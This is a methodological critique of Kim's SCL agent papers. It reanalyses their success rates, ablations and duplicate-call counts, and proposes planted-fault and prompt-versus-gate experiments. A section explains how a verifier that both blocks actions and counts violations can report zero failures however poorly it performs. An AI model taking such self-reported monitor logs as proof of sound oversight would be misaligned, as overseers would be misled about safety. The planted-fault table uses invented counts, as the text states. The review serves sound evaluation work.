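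| Measure | SCL | ReAct DocStore | ReAct | Self-Ask with Search | Zero-shot ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 86.3% | 76.8% | 74.1% | 73.9% | 70.5% |
| Goal fidelity | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Redundant calls per episode | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| Memory fidelity | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Unsupported assertions per 100 tool calls | 1.2 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

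SCL did best on all five measures. It still failed to reuse its readings correctly in 14% of episodes, as measured by memory fidelity, so Control probably let some misreadings through. According to Kim, most of SCL's failures began with a poor proposal, such as an email that missed a minor formatting requirement. The other agents failed in more varied ways. They lost or overwrote temperatures in the travel task, and they sometimes generated an image before checking the condition.

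Kim also predicted that SCL's logs would make errors easier to locate and explain, but none of the five measures tests this. A proper test would have people diagnose failed runs, some with the logs and some without.

### How certain the advantage is

SCL's success rate was 9.5 percentage points above that of the best rival, ReAct DocStore. Kim mentions confidence intervals but doesn't print any. If all 360 episodes per agent were independent, an approximate 95% interval for the gap would be

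9.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.863 × 0.137 ÷ 360 + 0.768 × 0.232 ÷ 360) × 100 ≈ 9.5 ± 5.6 points

The true advantage would then probably lie between about 4 and 15 points.

But the episodes aren't fully independent, because each template produced ten of them. An agent that misunderstands a template's wording may fail all ten, which then provide little more information than one. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the margin grows from 5.6 to 10.8 points and the interval includes zero. It excludes zero only if ρ is below about 0.2.

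This correction may be too harsh. If every agent received the same episodes, a hard template would lower all their scores, and much of its effect would cancel out in the comparison. The best analysis would calculate the gap between SCL and its rival for each of the 36 templates and then measure how much those gaps vary, but the paper doesn't give results for individual templates.

The number of episodes is also unclear. According to a note to the results, they are means over three seeds of 120 episodes per scenario, which would make 1,080 runs per agent. Four of the five success rates can't come from 360 pass-or-fail episodes. For example, 310 successes would give 86.1% and 311 would give 86.4%, so 86.3% isn't possible. All five rates are possible with 1,080 runs. But if Kim ran each of the 360 episodes three times, the repeats would add less information than new episodes, so 360 is still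 the safer number to use for the interval.

Kim also tested a second model on 60 episodes of the travel task and found differences in the same direction. The gap stayed stable when Kim changed the model's output settings. Raising the number of candidate cities from three to five lowered every agent's success by a few points, though SCL's fell somewhat less. Random noise in the tool results had little effect, which Kim attributes to SCL reusing its first reading. This keeps SCL's decisions consistent, but the first reading may still be inaccurate.

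### What the ablations separate

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Kim ran three on the travel task:

| Version of SCL | Task success | Redundant calls per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Control without external memory | 80.1% | 0.89 |
| External memory without Control | 78.6% | Not given |
| Neither | "Close to the prompt baselines" | Not given |

Kim concludes that memory and control "contribute independently and additively", but the paper reports too few figures to establish this. The full system's 86.3% success rate is an average over all three scenarios, and the paper doesn't give its rate on the travel task alone. If the full system also scored 86.3% on the travel task, removing memory would lower the success rate by 6.2 points and removing Control would lower it by 7.7. If the effects were additive, the version with neither would then score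 about 72.4%, which is within the range of the rival agents. Kim gives no exact figure to compare with this estimate.

The ablations also don't show which of the two parts contributes more. With 120 episodes per version, the 1.5-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

Another reason the version without memory is hard to interpret is that Control has no store to check proposals against, so it can't confirm that a cited record exists or find an earlier call. This version still succeeded in 80.1% of episodes, so some of SCL's performance may come from features other than the memory check, such as the fixed output format, the instructions to the model or the rule for when to stop.

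### Why repeated calls remained

SCL has a duplicate filter, but its agents still made 0.47 redundant calls per episode, or roughly 170 across 360 episodes. Kim counts only unjustified repeats as redundant, which are almost exactly the calls the filter should have blocked.

One possible explanation is the "salient context" in the filter's key. If it included something that changed on every pass, two identical calls would have different keys and both would run. The filter might also have compared the arguments as raw text while the scorer treated "Miami" and "miami" as the same city. Or the count might include repeats that the model proposed but Control blocked, in which case the filter could have worked perfectly. Retries after a failed call could also explain the repeats.

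The unit is also unclear. Kim defines the measure as calls per episode and uses that unit for the ablation, but the results table is headed "per 100 calls". At 0.47 per 100 calls, repeats would be rare. An agent that made four calls per episode would have made about seven redundant calls in the whole experiment.

Removing memory raised the figure to 0.89, so the store probably prevents repeats. The model reads the stored results and Control searches them, and either could prevent repeats. A repeat count for the version with memory but no Control would have separated these effects, but Kim doesn't give one.

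### Whether the prompt or the verifier reduced unsupported claims

SCL made 1.2 unsupported assertions per 100 tool calls, compared with 4.3 for the next-best agent. This is the largest relative difference in the experiment, but it could have come from the metaprompt, the standing instruction for SCL's model to cite stored evidence. The other agents did not have this instruction. Kim credits both Control and the metaprompt, which he describes as suppressing unsupported statements "at their source".

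The metaprompt seems the more likely cause for ordinary text, because Control examines proposed actions and their citations. If the model adds an unsupported remark to an email, checking that the recipient exists won't remove it. An instruction to write only what the evidence supports could affect every sentence.

The scoring could also favour SCL. Kim compared each assertion with the tool results and the memory trace, but SCL's memory contains judgments the model wrote, such as "Only Miami is hot". If the scorer accepted these judgments as support, one of SCL's claims could count as evidence for another. The rival agents had no such store. For every agent, a fair scorer would accept only tool results and the user's instruction as evidence.

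The ablations could have helped here too, but Kim doesn't report unsupported assertions for them. He also doesn't say whether the metaprompt stayed in place when he removed both memory and Control. If it did, the fall to roughly the rivals' level would suggest that the prompt alone does little for task success, though it might still reduce unsupported claims.

### The second SCL experiment

In *Bridging Symbolic Control and Neural Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Kim replaced the language model with a scripted program that follows the metaprompt's rules, so that every run would be identical and the results wouldn't depend on the quality of a model. The main test was the three-city travel task, which took four passes through the loop, one for each city's weather query and one for the final decision.

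Kim reports no violations of the three rules, no redundant calls and a complete log of 13 entries. The run shows that the modules work together and that the program can finish the task. It is a weak test of Control because the script included no actions that would break a rule. Kim also reports "100%" effectiveness at preventing repeats, but the script included no repeated calls to prevent. Running the program again would produce the same log, so more runs would not make the test stronger.

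Kim then compares the result with four other designs. Of these, only ReAct also appears in the first paper. Reflexion has the model write notes on its failures before trying again, AutoGPT is an early open-source autonomous agent, and MemGPT moves information between the prompt and outside storage.

| Design | Policy violations per task | Redundant tool calls | Completeness of audit trail | Conditional logic errors | Memory drift events |
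|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MemGPT | 1.5 | 1.2 | 70% | 8% | 0.8 |
| Reflexion | 2.1 | 1.9 | 55% | 12% | 3.4 |
| ReAct | 3.2 | 2.8 | 40% | 18% | 5.1 |
| AutoGPT | 4.5 | 3.4 | 30% | 22% | 6.2 |

Kim derived the four rivals' figures from error rates in three evaluations published in 2023, without running the rivals himself. Those evaluations used other tasks, and he doesn't show the derivation. The policy violation figures are especially hard to interpret, because the policies come from SCL's metaprompt, which the rivals never received.

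In the first paper, Kim ran ReAct and SCL on the same tasks with a real model and found a smaller difference. ReAct made 0.96 redundant calls per episode and SCL made 0.47, whereas this table shows about three times as many for ReAct and none for SCL.

The live travel planner in the second paper used the same loop with GPT-4o. It averaged 4.2 passes per task over more than 150 interactions, and Kim reports no policy violations and a completion rate of 98.7%. This is better evidence than the scripted run because a real model wrote the proposals. But the completion rate doesn't measure whether the planner chose the right city, and Kim doesn't report how many proposals Control rejected. The number was probably small if most users submitted the three-city task, which takes four passes when Control rejects nothing.

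### Why a gate tends to report no violations

In the demonstration, Control both enforced the rules and counted the violations. A verifier that does both can report zero violations no matter how badly it performs.

Suppose a model makes 100 proposals that break a rule. The verifier recognises and blocks 60 of them, and approves the other 40 as valid. If the log counts only violations that the verifier recognised and still allowed to run, the total is zero, and it would also be zero if the verifier had recognised none of the 100.

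In Kim's log, for example, the scripted run has an evidence citation rate of 100%, although the final decision cites three identifiers that match no stored record. A separate program that looked up each identifier would have counted three failures. The number of violations also leaves out good proposals that the verifier blocked, such as Plan A in the task-allocation example.

Even an independent count of zero wouldn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true violation rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no violations satisfies

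(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large

For 150 interactions, the limit is about 2%, which would mean a broken rule in 20 of every 1,000 tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 independent tasks without a violation. For four cases, the limit is 53%, and the four passes in the scripted run aren't a random sample.

### Limitations that Kim acknowledges

Kim calls the first paper's results preliminary and its gains reliable but "not dramatic". He acknowledges that the paper covers one main model, fixed tools and a few domains. He proposes to publish the test specifications in advance, release the program that generates the episodes and report effect sizes with their uncertainty.

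Kim lists more limitations in the second paper. He notes that its tasks take only four to seven passes and that nobody knows whether the design works over 20 or more. Both tasks involve planning, and the GPT-4o figures come from uncontrolled use, without repeated runs at different settings. He accepts that the comparison with other agents needs experiments on identical tasks. He also lists the metaprompt's wording and the overhead of validation as open issues. No user study has tested whether people understand the logs, which Kim says could become "explanation theater".

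If the language model can't compare two temperatures correctly, Control can prevent an invalid action but can't repair the model's reasoning. He lists this as a limitation, and it applies to memory checks in general.

### Later versions and independent evidence

Kim has since revised both papers, but the main results haven't changed. In the abstract of the first paper's extended revision, Kim repeats the 360 episodes, the 86.3% success rate and the 70.5–76.8% range for the rivals. He doesn't mention the results for several model families that he promised for a later version. The second paper's title now includes "with a Governance Layer", and Kim still claims zero policy violations and no redundant calls in its abstract.

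No independent team appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The closest evidence comes from 2026 experiments that added a verifier to an agent and changed little else. In the DeLoop experiments, blocking exact duplicates barely changed Qwen3-8B's success rate. Sankar and colleagues' Lean verifier didn't improve task completion with five Qwen models. These results suggest that much of SCL's 9.5-point advantage could come from its prompt, memory format and stopping rule. They don't contradict Kim's results, since a verifier can prevent harmful actions without increasing the number of completed tasks. None of these comparisons tested a memory check with one of the strongest models of autumn 2026.

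In Kim's one-question test of *Pool-Gated Retrieval*, the gated and ungated systems both used gpt-5.2, and neither invented the missing employment rate. Kim argues that the ungated system succeeded only because gpt-5.2 is well calibrated, and that a weaker model might have made up a figure. That is plausible and easy to test with more questions and models.

According to the same paper, the full SCL now enforces its retrieval rules with a formal specification, constraints that the program adds to the model's input, and a counter that triggers stronger warnings when the model keeps calling the same tool. The constraints and warnings both work by changing what the model reads, so comparing the whole system with a plain agent would mix the effects of prompting and checking. An experiment would need to remove one layer at a time to separate them.

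Jeong and Son (2026), in *How Much LLM Does a Self-Revising Agent Actually Need?*, address this wider problem of attribution. They ask how much of an agent's competence comes from the model and how much from the structure around it. To study this, they move the agent's state, confidence signals and action guards out of the model and into a program that a researcher can inspect. They present this as a way to make the question testable and don't claim a general answer.

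### A planted-fault test

A test of the verifier alone should use proposals whose correct verdicts are known in advance. Normal runs are a poor source, because a good model may make few mistakes and the verifier would have little to catch. The experimenter can instead plant the faults:

1. Save the memory store and the model's next proposal at many points in ordinary runs. SCL already stores a snapshot on every pass.
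2. Change one feature of each proposal, such as its citation, and keep some proposals unchanged. For repeats, change the age of the stored result or add an event that makes it out of date.
3. Have two people label each proposal "accept" or "reject" from the instruction and the store, without seeing the verifier's verdict. A third person settles disagreements.
4. Run the verifier on every case and save its verdict and reason.
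5. Count false acceptances and false blocks separately for each type of case.

The labels in the third step are needed because a planted fault doesn't always make a proposal wrong. If the experimenter removes one of two citations, the other may still be enough to support the proposal. The saved reasons matter because a verifier can reach the right verdict by accident, for instance by rejecting an unsupported booking as a duplicate.

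The test cases also have to be new to the verifier's developers, unlike the debugging failures that serve as examples in *Evidence-Obligation Pool-Gated Retrieval*.

The next table uses invented counts to show how the results might look. In the examples, the store holds 68°F for San Francisco and 82°F for Miami, and a flight needs a reading above 77°F.

| Type of case | Example | Correct verdict | Cases | Accepted | Rejected |
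|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing citation | Miami flight with no evidence | Reject | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Unresolvable citation | Miami flight citing a record that doesn't exist | Reject | 100 | 2 | 98 |
| Unsupporting citation | Miami flight citing San Francisco's 68°F | Reject | 100 | 24 | 76 |
| Needless repeat | Miami query one minute after the last | Reject | 100 | 14 | 86 |
| Needed repeat | Miami query after the reading has expired | Accept | 100 | 70 | 30 |
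| Sound first-time step | Miami flight citing Miami's 82°F | Accept | 300 | 288 | 12 |

The verifier wrongly accepted 40 of the 400 bad proposals (10%) and wrongly blocked 42 of the 400 good ones (10.5%). Its two main weaknesses were missing 24% of the citations that did not support the agent's decision and blocking 30% of the repeated tool calls that were needed.

The mix of cases matters as much as the number. The two conditions printed in Kim's second paper would catch every missing citation and every word-for-word repeat, so they would get a perfect score on a test with only those two faults. On the full set, they would accept all 200 proposals whose citations can't be resolved or don't support them. They would also block all 100 repeated calls that are needed, because neither condition checks how old the stored result is.

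A planted set contains far more faults than normal use, so the experimenter has to adjust the results before using them to predict how the verifier will perform on live proposals. Suppose 1,000 live proposals include 900 sound first-time steps, 50 needed repeats, 30 steps whose citations don't support them and 20 needless repeats. At the error rates in the table, the verifier would correctly reject 40 bad proposals and wrongly block 51 good ones. More than half of its rejections would be mistakes, even though it judged about 90% of the planted cases correctly.

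### Separating the prompt from the gate

A verifier that does well on planted faults may still not improve the agent, because the model also has to respond sensibly to a rejection. To test this, an experimenter can run the same tasks with four versions of the agent:

- **Neither:** a plain prompt, with no gate.
- **Prompt only:** instructions to cite evidence and avoid repeats, with no gate.
- **Gate only:** the plain prompt, with a verifier that can block steps.
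- **Both:** the instructions and the gate.

The difference between "prompt only" and "both" is the effect of the gate on an agent that already has the instructions. Kim's account of unsupported claims lacks this comparison. All four versions need the same model, tools, memory store and output format. The format must include an evidence field even under the plain prompt, or the gate would reject almost every proposal for lacking a citation.

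In the versions without a gate, the verifier can still run and record its verdicts while the program ignores them. This shows which steps the verifier would have blocked and whether those steps did any harm. If the prompt causes most of the improvement, the number of bad proposals will already fall in the "prompt only" version.

Any rejection also gives the model another attempt, which may help even if the verdict was arbitrary. To control for this, a fifth version can reject proposals at random, as often as the real gate does, and ask the model to check its evidence. The real gate should do better than the random one.

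The experimenter should judge success from the state of the world at the end of each run, such as which flight the agent booked and which emails it sent, rather than from the gate's log. Google Research's *Science One Framework* applies a similar principle to papers written by AI. Its audit checks whether rerunning the code reproduces the reported scores and whether the described methods match the code. People who score the agent's text for unsupported claims shouldn't know which version wrote it, so the experimenter has to remove the gate's messages first.

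Running the same tasks with each version makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the gate turns 30 failures into successes across 400 tasks and turns 14 successes into failures. The net gain is 16 tasks, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 3.2 points. With two separate groups of 400 tasks and success rates of 80% and 84%, the margin would be about 5.3 points, so the 4-point difference could be due to chance. The 14 spoiled tasks also show which of the gate's rules need repair. If the tasks come from templates, the experimenter should treat each template as a single group in this calculation.

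The experiment should include several models, since the semantic filter for repeated searches helped Qwen models but hurt LLaMA models. It should also record the cost and duration of every run, including abandoned ones. A verifier written in code may take well under a millisecond, as the three-signal controller did, but a rejection that leads to another model call can still add several seconds. An average can hide these delays, so the results should include the median and 95th-percentile run times.
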